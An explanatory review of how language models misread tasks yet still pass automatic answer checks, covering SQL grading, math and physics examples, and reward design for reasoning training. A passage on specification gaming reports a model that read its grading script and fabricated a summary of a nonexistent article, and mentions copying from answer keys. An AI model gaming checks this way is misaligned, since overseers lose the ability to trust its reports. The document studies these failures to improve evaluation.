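# Correct answers produced by misreading the task

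## How a wrong reading can give a right answer

A language model sometimes answers a slightly different question from the one it was asked. Its answer is then usually wrong, and the grader marks it wrong. Occasionally the two questions have the same answer, so the response passes, and checking the final answer doesn't show that the model solved the wrong problem. Researchers have begun to study these cases because developers measure language models, and increasingly train them, by checking final answers automatically.

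### An example from databases

Companies use language models to turn questions in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Suppose a manager wants the names of all employees aged 34 or over. A correct query is

`SELECT name FROM staff WHERE age >= 34`

The model writes

`SELECT name FROM staff WHERE age > 34`

which leaves out anyone who is exactly 34. To grade it, a test program runs both queries on a small table and compares the results.

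| name | age |
|---|---|
| Alice | 41 |
| Ben | 29 |
| Chloe | 52 |

Both queries return Alice and Chloe, so the model's query passes. If the table also included Dana, aged 34, the correct query would return three names and the model's query would still return two. The small table lacked the one kind of row for which the two queries return different results.

The pair of conditions comes from *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020), which studied how grading on a single database lets wrong queries pass. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) describes another case, in which a query omits a condition on salary but passes because every relevant employee in the test data earns enough to meet it. Wrong queries can also pass when a table is sparse, because many of them return nothing, as does the correct query. Comparing results is nonetheless the dominant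 method in text-to-SQL benchmarks, according to *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026).

Real benchmarks contain such pairs. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches for a database on which a model's query and the human-written reference query give different results. One question in BIRD, a widely used benchmark, asks how many male patients underwent testing between 1995 and 1997, were later diagnosed with Behcet disease and did not stay in hospital. One query counts examinations and the other counts distinct patients, but both return 2 on the official test database. A single such patient with two examinations would make the results differ. The wording arguably allows either count, and the paper classes the question as ambiguous, so the agreement is a coincidence but the model did not clearly make a mistake.

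### What counts as a misreading

The intended problem is the problem as posed, and the model's reading is the problem the model actually works on. A misreading is a reading that differs from the intended problem in a condition, quantity, rule or goal. The checker is whatever decides pass or fail: an answer key, a test suite, a proof assistant (a program that verifies formal proofs) or another model acting as judge. A rewarded misreading is one whose final result passes the check.

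The employee query results from misreading a condition. A model can also misread the goal. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) gives the example of a model that computes an area when it should find a perimeter. For most rectangles, this produces an answer that doesn't match the answer key, but a 3 by 6 rectangle has a perimeter of 18 and an area of 18, so the model's answer would be marked correct.

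Using the wrong quantity can produce a right answer in the same way. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses computer-generated school mathematics problems. In one, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the gut) and 21 salivary glands. To find the number of organs in one manatee, a solver should add the glands to the ilea. Adding the number of manatees to the ilea is meaningless but gives the same total, because the numbers of glands and manatees are both 21. The paper's checker catches the substitution only because it compares which quantities each step uses as well as their values.

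This can happen more easily in physics problems, since the solver first has to work out what situation the text describes. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, call the failure "modeling drift" and describe it as a set of errors "about which problem is being solved". In their main example, a ball rolls along a rail described as horizontal. The model places the two ends of the rail at different heights, derives an impossible negative value for a squared speed, and then removes the contradiction by setting the electric field given in the problem to zero.

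Several schemes for sorting model errors have a separate category for misreading. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) lists "prompt misinterpretation" beside calculation errors, reasoning errors and five other classes. Such schemes can mislead about how often misreading occurs if researchers apply them only to failures. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* sorted samples of incorrect responses, which exclude misreadings that led to correct answers.

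Most of the available figures are for flawed positives, a broader category that covers any response with a correct final answer and invalid reasoning. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a flawed positive as a response whose answer matches the key but which has at least one logically invalid step. It reports that these made up 20–40% of correct responses in the three models it tested on mathematics. That range includes guesses and skipped steps as well as misreadings, so it is a poor guide to how common misreadings are. The formal definition may also exclude some misreadings. A model that takes "34 or over" to mean "over 34" may reason correctly from there, and a reviewer who checks only whether each step follows from the last will find nothing wrong.

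### Traces, outcome scoring and training by reward

Current models usually write out their working before they answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes this reasoning trace, or chain of thought, as a stream of synthetic text that comes before the answer to a complex query. Researchers can look for misreadings directly with a reasoning audit, which means inspecting the trace, or the method the model states, to see which problem the model worked on. Where there is no usable trace, they can try a paraphrase test, which means rewording the question and checking whether the answer stays the same.

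Suppose a physics question asks whether a frequency goes up or down, and the model argues about an amplitude instead. With only two possible answers, the model still has a fair chance of giving the right one, and only the trace would show that it argued about the wrong quantity. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 237 written solutions to difficult physics questions step by step, recording whether the final answer was correct and where the first false step, if any, occurred.

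Outcome scoring judges a response only by its final answer or end state, usually as pass or fail. It is practical because comparing an answer with a key takes almost no effort, while reading a long derivation takes an expert or a second model, and both make mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists and a pair of debating models mark the solutions separately. The two sets of marks agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was correct. When both sets marked an error, it was at the same step only 51.4% of the time.

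Much of the training of reasoning models also relies on outcome scoring, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), which sets out a training recipe for openly available models, introduced the term. Earlier methods trained a separate model to predict which responses people would prefer and used its predictions as the reward. RLVR replaces that model with a simple verification function. The model being trained produces several responses to a task, the function gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes responses like the successful ones more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, compares each response's reward with the rewards of the others sampled for the same task.

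The reward need not depend directly on what the trace contains. Puduppully and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an influential early reasoning model, was trained with rewards only for a correct answer and the right output format. Under such a scheme, the model that found the perimeter of the 3 by 6 rectangle and the model that found its area both receive a reward of 1.

Whether the checker has made an error there depends on what its designers wanted. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) distinguish the reward a designer intends from the reward the checker emits. The point for 18 is correct if the designer intends to reward only correct answers, however the model reached them, but it is a false positive if the designer intends to reward valid reasoning. The same problem can arise with a stricter checker such as Lean, a proof assistant. Lean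 certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement but, as Gupta and Joshi observe, not that the statement encodes the intended problem. A model can therefore misstate a theorem in Lean and then give a valid proof of the misstatement.

### The share of passing answers that rest on a misreading

How much this matters for a given test depends on three quantities. The misreading rate, m, is the fraction of responses in which the model works on the wrong problem. The coincidence rate, k, is the chance that the answer to a misread problem passes the check for the intended one. The third quantity, q, is the model's accuracy when it reads the task correctly.

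Take 1,000 responses to four-option questions, with m = 0.1, k = 0.25 and q = 0.6. The model misreads 100 questions, and 25 of those responses pass by coincidence. It reads the other 900 correctly and gets 540 of them right. Of the 565 passing responses, 25 rest on a misreading, or 4.4%. In general, misreadings contribute mk to the pass rate and correct readings contribute (1 − m)q, so

share of passing answers that rest on a misreading = mk / (mk + (1 − m)q)

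The values below are illustrative and come from no experiment. All of them assume that the model misreads one task in ten.

| type of answer | k | share if q = 0.6 | share if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a number | 0.02 | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| one of four options | 0.25 | 4.4% | 22% |
| yes or no | 0.5 | 8.5% | 36% |

Passing responses are most likely to rest on misreadings when answers are coarse and tasks are hard. Coarse answers raise k because there are fewer possible answers, so a misread problem is more likely to share its answer with the intended one. Hard tasks lower q, which reduces the number of passes from correct readings but not the number from coincidence. The odds that a passing response rests on a misreading are m/(1 − m) multiplied by k/q. If k is well below q, a pass is good evidence that the model read the task correctly. If k equals q, a pass carries no information about the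 reading. If k exceeds q, as in the bottom right corner of the table, misreadings are more common among passing responses than among responses in general.

That case is extreme. Someone who reads a yes-or-no question correctly and then tosses a coin is right half the time, so accuracy falls to 10% only if the question leads even careful readers to the wrong answer. The 22% for four-option questions is unusual for the same reason, but less so. Hard problems with numeric answers are more typical, and for them the share stays near 2%.

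Some evidence fits the part about difficulty. Ding and colleagues sampled many responses per problem, grouped the problems by how often the model got them right, and found that flawed positives were most common where accuracy was low. This result again covers the wider class, not just misreadings, and they used a model as a judge to detect the flaws. It therefore supports the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size for misreadings.

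An average over a whole benchmark can hide how concentrated these correct answers are in the hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with m = 0.02 and q = 0.9, and half are hard, with m = 0.18 and q = 0.3. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.6. With four options, misreadings produce about 4% of correct answers overall, but under 1% on the easy tasks and about 15% on the hard ones.

Counting the possible answers is a poor way to estimate the coincidence rate, the least familiar of the three quantities. The school mathematics problems that Puduppully and colleagues used have arithmetic that wraps around at 23, so there are 23 possible answers. If these were equally common, a blind guess would be right about 4% of the time. But a program that always answers zero scores about 15%, because a zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero.

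With multiple-choice questions the wrong options matter as much as their number. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, split the probability of reward into a part from valid reasoning and a part from invalid reasoning, which has the same form as the formula above but again covers the wider class. They then model the chance that invalid reasoning hits the correct option as

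(1 − λ)s + λ/n

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of pure guessing and s is the model's pull toward the correct option in spite of its flawed reasoning. When the wrong options are feeble, s is high and nearly any line of thought ends at the right one. Good wrong options lower s. An examiner who expects people to confuse area with perimeter can put the area among the choices, and the misreading then leads straight to a wrong answer. So k for a four-option question may sit far above 0.25 or close to zero. Guo and colleagues found that with strong wrong options even two-way questions, where a guess succeeds half the time, could support useful training.

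Zhong and colleagues measured this for database queries. They took the reference queries of Spider, another text-to-SQL benchmark, and made an average of 94 small edits to each, changing a comparison sign, altering a number or dropping a condition. On a single test database, 5% of the edited queries returned the same result as the original. When a thousand randomly generated databases were used, fewer than 1% matched it on all of them. If real misreadings resembled those edits, k would be about 0.05 on one database and below 0.01 with enough databases. Models' actual mistakes may well be less random than mechanical edits, and a few of the edits left the meaning of the query unchanged.

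### Other routes to the same answer

A model can arrive at 18, the correct perimeter of the earlier 3 by 6 rectangle, in several ways. One model computes the area instead, which is also 18. Another understands the question but makes two errors that cancel out, adding 3 and 6 to get 8 and then doubling 8 to get 18. A third may recall 18 from the same exercise in its training data. A fourth, with access to the grader's files, copies the number from the answer key. Outcome scoring gives all four responses full marks, but only the first model misread the question.

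The copied answer is an example of what researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In its best-known example, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 a batch of tasks in which one task file was empty. The model opened the grading script, found that it checked only the format of submissions, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

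Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as specification gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly. The definition does not require intent by the model, so it includes a rewarded misreading. The cases still differ in practice, because the invented summary depended on what the model found in the grading script, whereas a model that mistakes perimeter for area would do so even without a grader.

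Training complicates that test. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on an online forum, distinguishes task gaming, where a model cheats on a task, from misspecified-reward exploitation, where training reinforces high-scoring behavior that the developers would not want to reward. A misreading is not task gaming, but if training rewards the same misreading until it becomes a habit, the result is misspecified-reward exploitation, even though the model never cheated.

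In real data these categories are hard to separate. Yeadon and colleagues found reasoning errors in 24 of 154 correct solutions, and they list memorized items, lucky guesses and errors that cancel out as possible routes to a right answer. Their labels record the first false step but not its cause. In a pilot they asked annotators to name the type of error, but about three quarters of the judgments fell into two categories, and they dropped the question. With SQL, the reference query can also be wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 queries that had passed the official test but that their tool then showed to differ from the reference query. The model's query was wrong in 26% of cases and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In most of the others, the human-written reference was wrong.

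### Three views

Researchers disagree about what to do. Some think scoring the final answer is enough, because coincidentally correct answers are uncommon and, as some studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey conclude, an imperfect checker can be good enough to train on. Others, including Yang and colleagues in the case of physics, argue that the reward must check how the model read the task, by scoring premises, intermediate values or behavior on changed inputs as well as the answer. A third group thinks the question or the checker is often at fault, so clearer wording, correct references and tests that distinguish similar problems should come before any change to how models reason.

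## The view that scoring the final answer is enough

The case for outcome scoring is that when a problem has many possible answers, a correct reading is usually much more likely to pass than a misreading. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and misreads it in half of them. If a correct reading passes with probability q = 0.6 and a misreading with probability k = 0.02, the 50 correct readings produce 30 passes on average and the 50 misreadings produce one. Training on these rewards should make the model read the problem correctly more often, even though the checker scores only the final answer.

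Final answers are also easy to check and hard to dispute. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its models put their answers to math problems in a box so that a program could compare them with the key, and it ran their code against test cases. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes such rules as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". For the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company avoided learned reward models, including those that score individual steps, because it had seen models learn to exploit them in large-scale training. On this view, a judge that reads the reasoning may reject a few answers that were correct by luck but give the trained model something new to exploit.

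*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the data cover the relevant behavior well enough, learning from final answers and learning from step scores need similar amounts of data, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. A much larger gap might have justified the risk of scoring steps. The polynomial factor can still be large in practice, and an earlier experiment favored checking steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained on step labels were better at picking a correct solution from 500 candidates than those trained on final answers. That paper identifies false positives as the main weakness of final-answer checking.

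### Why rewarding answers can favor valid reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn the argument about pass rates into a theorem about GRPO. They define p as the probability that a response to a question has valid reasoning, α as the probability that valid reasoning leads to the correct answer, and β as the probability that invalid reasoning does. Their main assumption is that α is greater than β, which they expect of any model that has gained enough knowledge and logic from earlier training. They also assume that the model samples many responses per question and that these don't all receive the same reward.

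The average reward for the question is then

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

GRPO gives each response an "advantage", which is its reward minus this average, divided by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely. The expected advantages are

valid reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

invalid reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

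If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so each update raises p on average.

If p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the average reward is 0.26 and σ is about 0.44. Valid reasoning then has an expected advantage of 1.46, and invalid reasoning has one of −0.36. An invalid response that passes by luck still gets an advantage of 1.69, the same as a valid response that passes. But nine in ten invalid responses fail, each with an advantage of −0.59, so the average for invalid reasoning is negative.

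The algebra works for any two groups with different pass rates. If the groups are correct readings and misreadings, α becomes q and β becomes k, and training favors correct readings as long as q is greater than k.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived the same kind of condition for checkers that make mistakes. If good solutions pass the checker at a higher rate than bad ones, the bad solutions die out, and the checker's mistakes only slow this down. If the rates are equal, there is no systematic change, and if bad solutions pass at a higher rate, they take over. They tested this by training a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, and accuracy on separate test problems rose or fell as the theory predicted. Their analysis also shows that training cannot amplify a solution the model never produces, so if a model misreads a question on every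 attempt, there is no correct reading for the reward to strengthen.

### The dispute over repeated attempts

The theorem bears on a wider dispute about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. Much of the evidence uses Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of K responses passes. (This K is unrelated to the coincidence rate k.) In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with the same models before reinforcement learning, called base models. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at K = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce,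 without adding new ones.

Lucky guesses complicate this comparison. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems from a grade-school set and, excluding one unclear case, for 5 of 6 from AIME 2024.

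Wen and colleagues thought that luck mattered more than this. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if its final answer is correct and a judging model approves its reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning on 17,000 math problems. The judge, a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, received each problem with a solution and had to look for calculation errors, faulty logic, misunderstood concepts and missing steps, even where the answer was right. It checked each solution three times, and the researchers also read some of the disputed cases.

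They later repeated the check with larger judges from OpenAI. The table gives the totals of their published counts for the largest judge, gpt-oss-120b, whose decisions were the majority of three verdicts. Each column covers 30 problems, with 1,024 responses per problem.

| | AIME 2024, base | AIME 2024, trained | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| problems with a correct answer at least once | 26 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
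| problems with a correct answer and approved reasoning at least once | 15 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| responses with a correct answer | 2,687 | 15,644 | 1,098 | 11,051 |
| responses with a correct answer and approved reasoning | 1,717 | 9,149 | 541 | 9,172 |
| share of correct answers with approved reasoning | 64% | 58% | 49% | 83% |

The base model nearly matches the trained model after 1,024 attempts when only final answers are scored, but it falls well behind when the reasoning is scored too. Training rewarded only the answer, yet responses with both a correct answer and approved reasoning became 5 times as common on the 2024 problems and 17 times as common on the 2025 problems. On one 2025 problem, the base model gave the right answer 160 times and the trained model 154 times, so scoring only the answers would rate them about equal. The judge approved none of the base model's solutions and 136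 of the trained model's.

This is good evidence that answer-only rewards can improve reasoning. However, the judge's rejections include every kind of flawed positive, so they don't show how many were misreadings. The last row also shows that more valid reasoning overall does not always make a passing answer more trustworthy. On the 2024 problems, the share of correct answers with approved reasoning fell slightly, as the trained model gave many more correct answers to problems it seldom solved with a sound derivation.

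The result was also less general than first reported. In the first version of their paper, from 2025, Wen and colleagues reported that training improved CoT-Pass@K for all values of K. The final version reports a clear improvement on the two AIME sets, weaker effects on two easier benchmarks and no improvement on the fifth, which contains many physics problems. For programming, where it is hard to pass a set of tests by luck, Wen and colleagues used ordinary Pass@K and found that a trained model outperformed its starting model even with many attempts.

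Later work has also weakened the original finding about Pass@K. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-tested nine public models and found only one statistically supported reversal, which disappeared after correction for multiple tests. Length limits had distorted some comparisons, because base models more often ran out of space before answering. With a generous limit and 1,060 new problems, two small models did fall behind their base model at high K, but two larger ones did not. The losses came from the 2–3% of problems where the base model sometimes succeeded but the trained model had converged on one wrong answer. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) likewise found that some problems became solvable during training while others stopped being solvable. Neither side's general claim holds up, because training adds some solutions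 and loses others.

### Tasks on which a misreading passes just as often

The theorem does not hold when its main assumption is false. For example, a problem might ask for the perimeter of a 3 by 6 rectangle, whose area and perimeter are both 18. If a model computes areas correctly in 98% of attempts and perimeters in 90%, misreading the problem as asking for area earns more reward on average than reading it correctly, and training on that problem alone would favor the misreading.

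Defenders of outcome scoring can answer that no one trains a model on a single rectangle. Almost any other rectangle exposes the confusion, so a varied set of problems penalizes the habit. This answer works when the coincidences are scattered, but not when the checker has the same gap on every task. If none of the test databases contains a row with a value of exactly 34, a model that writes "over 34" for "34 or over" passes every time, and more training questions of the same kind will not correct it. Adding such rows to the test data would, and defenders can accept that remedy without scoring any reasoning.

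A misreading can also spread for a while even when the assumption holds. The theorem compares valid reasoning with all invalid reasoning, but the same formula applies to any single kind of response, whose expected advantage is its pass rate minus the average reward, divided by σ. In the earlier example the average reward was 0.26, so a particular misreading that passes half the time would at first become more common. It would start to decline only when the average reward rose above 0.5. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

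### What happens on single problems

On some AIME problems, training raised the number of correct answers without improving the reasoning. On problem 13 of the first 2024 exam, correct answers rose from 194 to 666 out of 1,024, while those with approved reasoning went from 23 to 22. On problem 11 of the second exam, correct answers barely changed (266 before training and 263 after), but those with approved reasoning fell from 175 to 84. The theorem concerns the questions used in training, so it does not cover these test problems. The counts still show that an average gives little information about a single task. On the 2024 exams, five of the 30 problems account for more than half of the trained model's correct answers with rejected reasoning.

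A different limit appeared on the training questions. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves, the model learned to answer most of those questions correctly nearly every time. Yet for the median question, the judge approved the reasoning in only about 70% of the correct responses. If every response to a question has the correct final answer, every advantage is zero, and the reward no longer distinguishes valid solutions from flawed ones. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding answers alone may be unable to remove the remaining flaws.

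How much that matters depends on how serious the flaws are. *EP-GRPO* (2026) had a language model mark the steps in responses to 500 math problems. In correctly answered problems, 6.6% of the steps were wrong, and GRPO rewarded them along with the rest. This figure, too, covers flawed reasoning in general, not misreading specifically. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on solutions written by the trained model, and its accuracy on new problems improved markedly even when they used only solutions with identified errors. They found these solutions were longer and better structured than the base model's and had fewer severe mistakes. A defender of scoring only the final answer can reasonably say many of the remaining flaws are minor. A misread condition is harder to excuse, because the same misreading may give a wrong answer on the next task.

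One of their examples contains a clear misreading. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than the square of one diagonal for every rhombus whose corners lie on a given hyperbola. The base model treated the rhombus as a square and answered 480, which is correct. But the square that fits this hyperbola has a squared diagonal of 960. The model reached 480 because it also gave one corner the wrong coordinates, which halved the result. Without the second error, the misreading would have led to a wrong answer, as defenders of outcome scoring expect when many answers are possible.

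### Whether the judge notices errors

The AIME results depend on a judge that can recognize bad reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested this by damaging 720 correct solutions in controlled ways. The judge that Wen and colleagues used for their main results accepted 90% of the untouched solutions, 92% of those with a wrong number in the middle of the reasoning, and 71% of those where only the final answer was wrong.

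Two larger judges were much better at catching wrong final answers, accepting 18% and 34% of them, but they also missed the altered numbers. They accepted more wrong answers, 25% and 54%, when the reasoning consistently gave the same wrong answer. This is especially worrying for misreadings because a model that misreads a question and then works carefully will produce reasoning that agrees with its answer. The study did not test misreadings directly, so it is unclear how often these judges would miss one.

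Wen and colleagues' comparison has some protection against this problem. It includes only responses with correct answers, so a judge that approved every correct answer would have approved nearly all of them, and the two metrics would have agreed. Instead, the judges rejected about half of the base model's correct responses to the 2025 problems. The altered numbers may also have looked like typos, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each one affected later steps. But the judges in Wen and colleagues' comparison could have been responding partly to presentation. On the training problems, the trained model's solutions were typically more than twice as long as the base model's, and a fuller explanation may look sounder than it is.

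The metric also seems less useful for newer models. Taşaltı and colleagues measured how far scores fell when the judge had to approve the reasoning as well as the answer. With 64 attempts per problem, the average drop was 19.7 percentage points for models of the Qwen2.5 generation, which Wen and colleagues had studied, but 4.1 points for more recent ones. The smaller drop could reflect better reasoning or errors that the judge can't detect.

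Even a perfect judge would assess only the written text. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on 40 kinds of task and found that on 19 of them, its answers depended less on its written reasoning after training. The study's two measures of reasoning quality both improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

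*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes another way to reduce the role of luck, without using a judge: counting a problem as solved only if a set proportion of the responses are correct. This filters out random guesses, which rarely succeed often enough, but not a flawed method that consistently gives the right answer. On the last problem of the first 2024 AIME exam, the trained model was correct in 1,010 of 1,024 responses, enough to meet a 98% threshold, but the judge approved the reasoning in only 48 of them.

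## The view that the reward must check how the task was read

If a misreading keeps producing correct answers, scoring only the answers does not discourage the misreading. Some researchers therefore want a score that checks more than the final answer. Such a score can distinguish two responses that end in the same number, as long as it measures something on which they differ.

The comparison between the two kinds of feedback goes back to Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained models on grade-school math with feedback on either the final answer (outcome feedback) or each reasoning step (process feedback). Both led to similar rates of wrong answers, but they differed in the reasoning behind the correct ones. The best earlier work had faulty reasoning in 14.0% of its correct answers. The team cut this to 3.4%,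 which required either feedback on steps or a reward model that approximated it. They recommend scoring answers where a reliable and complete check exists, and scoring steps in most other cases. Their figures cover all flawed reasoning, not just misreading.

Most of the early evidence came from mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* said it was unknown how far the benefits of step feedback would extend to other fields. Step feedback can also miss a misreading. Yang and colleagues point out that even a theorem prover that verifies every step checks each one only against the premises the model has already adopted, so for physics problems they score the premises themselves.

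### Modeling drift in a physics problem

Yang and colleagues' main example of modeling drift is a problem about a charged ball on a smooth horizontal rail. A spring launches the ball, which has mass m, along the rail from A to B, where its speed is √(gR). The ball then climbs a quarter circle of radius R to a point O, which is R higher than B and R further along. From B onward, an electric field pushes the ball diagonally upward with a force of √2 mg. One question is how fast the ball is moving at O.

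The force has a horizontal part and a vertical part, each equal to mg, and the ball moves a distance R in both directions. The field therefore does 2mgR of work and gravity does −mgR, so the ball gains mgR of kinetic energy:

½mv² = ½mgR + mgR, which gives v = √(3gR)

The model instead placed B a distance R above A, derived v² = −gR, and set the electric field to zero to remove the contradiction.

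Yang and colleagues do not report whether any part of this response passed. The speed at O depends on the field, so a model that ignores the field should get it wrong, as defenders of outcome scoring would expect. But the answer to the first question, the energy stored in the spring, is ½mgR with or without a field beyond B, so a model that ignored the field could still earn credit for it.

### Scoring the setup and the solution

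Their training method makes the model write its response in two blocks. The modeling block lists the objects in the problem, the constraints on them, a way of organizing the problem (such as a timeline or a set of coordinates), the governing equations and a plan. A reference version comes from the problem statement and its worked solution. A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, extracts short facts from both versions, and a program compares the two lists, with GPT-4o-mini matching facts that differ only in wording. There are three kinds of fact:

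- which law applies to which quantity, and at what stage of the problem
- which variable links one equation to another
- which assumption an equation needs, such as the absence of friction

For each kind, the program computes an F1 score from precision (the share of the model's facts that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's facts that the model included):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

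If the reference contains five facts and the model lists four, three of which match, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. The modeling reward, R_M, is the mean of the three F1 scores. A model that omits the electric field should get a lower R_M, whatever its final answer.

The solving block contains the derivation in pseudocode. A small translation model turns it into Python, and a checker built for that problem runs an average of about seven tests on the program. The checkers draw on a library of 147 physical laws. Some tests check relations such as the conservation of energy, and others check that the intermediate values agree with the final answer. Perturbation tests change an input and check that the output responds as it should. The solving reward, R_S, is the share of tests passed.

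In the ball problem, one perturbation test increases R by 10% and reruns the model's program. The speed at O should grow with the square root of R, or by about 4.9%. This test would miss some errors, such as one in a sample response that listed all the forces correctly but left out the work done by the horizontal part of the field, and gave the speed as √(gR). That wrong speed also grows with the square root of R, so only the energy test catches it. Changing the field strength would be a better test for the original misreading, because a program that had set the field to zero would return the same speed as before.

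The same response shows why Yang and colleagues score both blocks. Its setup named the right forces, so the modeling reward could not distinguish it from a correct solution. The full reward also includes R_A, the score for the final answers:

R = 0.4 R_M + 0.4 R_S + 0.2 R_A

These weights can reverse the ranking that outcome scoring gives. A response with a perfect setup and derivation but an error in the last line earns 0.8. A response that misreads the problem, earns half marks for both setup and derivation, and happens to reach the right answer earns 0.6.

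### Gains in physics and what explains them

The table shows the percentage of sub-questions that two sizes of the model Qwen3-VL (4 and 8 billion parameters) answered correctly on two physics benchmarks, PhysReason and PHYSICS. The judge in the third row, a language model that rated whole responses from 1 to 5, was the strongest alternative in every column.

| training reward | PhysReason, 4B | PhysReason, 8B | PHYSICS, 4B | PHYSICS, 8B |
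|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 28.6 | 30.0 | 13.1 | 18.5 |
| final answer only | 30.4 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| judge's rating | 32.6 | 37.1 | 17.9 | 23.8 |
| setup, solution and answer | 44.8 | 47.9 | 22.2 | 29.0 |

The largest gains over the judge were 12.2 points on PhysReason and 5.2 on PHYSICS. A third model, Gemma 3, gained 7.6 and 1.6 points. The test sets were small (120 and 99 problems), but three training runs of the 8B model with different random seeds gave similar results on PhysReason (48.1 ± 0.9). After training only on PhysReason, the 8B model also scored 15.2% on olympiad physics, against 6.2% for the version trained on final answers, and solved three more of the 30 problems on the 2026 AIME.

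Both new rewards contributed. The 8B model scored 44.0 on PhysReason without the solving reward and 45.3 without the modeling reward, both well above the judge's 37.1. On the difficult problems, removing the solving reward lowered the score more than removing the modeling reward did, probably because a long derivation has more steps that can go wrong after a correct setup.

Part of the gain came from an earlier stage of training, in which the models imitated worked solutions. For the new method, Yang and colleagues had rewritten these solutions into the two blocks. Without this stage, the 8B model's score fell to 37.3, still above the 31.4 of a model trained the same way but with a judge that saw the reference solution. Training the judged model on the rewritten solutions raised its score only to 32.9, so the format alone does not explain the advantage.

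This is good evidence that the method improves accuracy, but only indirect evidence that it reduces misreading, because the benchmark grader scored final answers, not the reasoning. Yang and colleagues did not count how often models drifted before and after training, or how often drifted reasoning led to a correct answer.

The new rewards may also help because they give the model more to learn from. With answer scores alone, 29.9% of GRPO's groups had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. Adding the checker reduced the figure to 9.3%, mostly by giving partial credit to wrong answers. This can't be the whole explanation, since the judge's ratings also allowed partial credit and helped much less.

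### Correct answers from unsound solutions

Mathematics provides more direct evidence about correct answers. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on final answers and collected four responses to each of 170 problems. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to draft categories of solutions that reached the correct answer through unsound reasoning. Four human annotators then checked and sorted the responses.

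| type of flaw | cases | example |
|---|---|---|
| neglected preconditions | 34 | dividing by x without checking that x is not zero |
| numerical coincidence | 22 | cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| overgeneralization | 21 | testing three cases and declaring a general rule |
| Miracle Steps | 21 | suddenly writing the right value after steps that don't lead to it |
| unverified assumptions | 18 | assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true of the largest one |
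| irrelevant errors | 15 | finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value |

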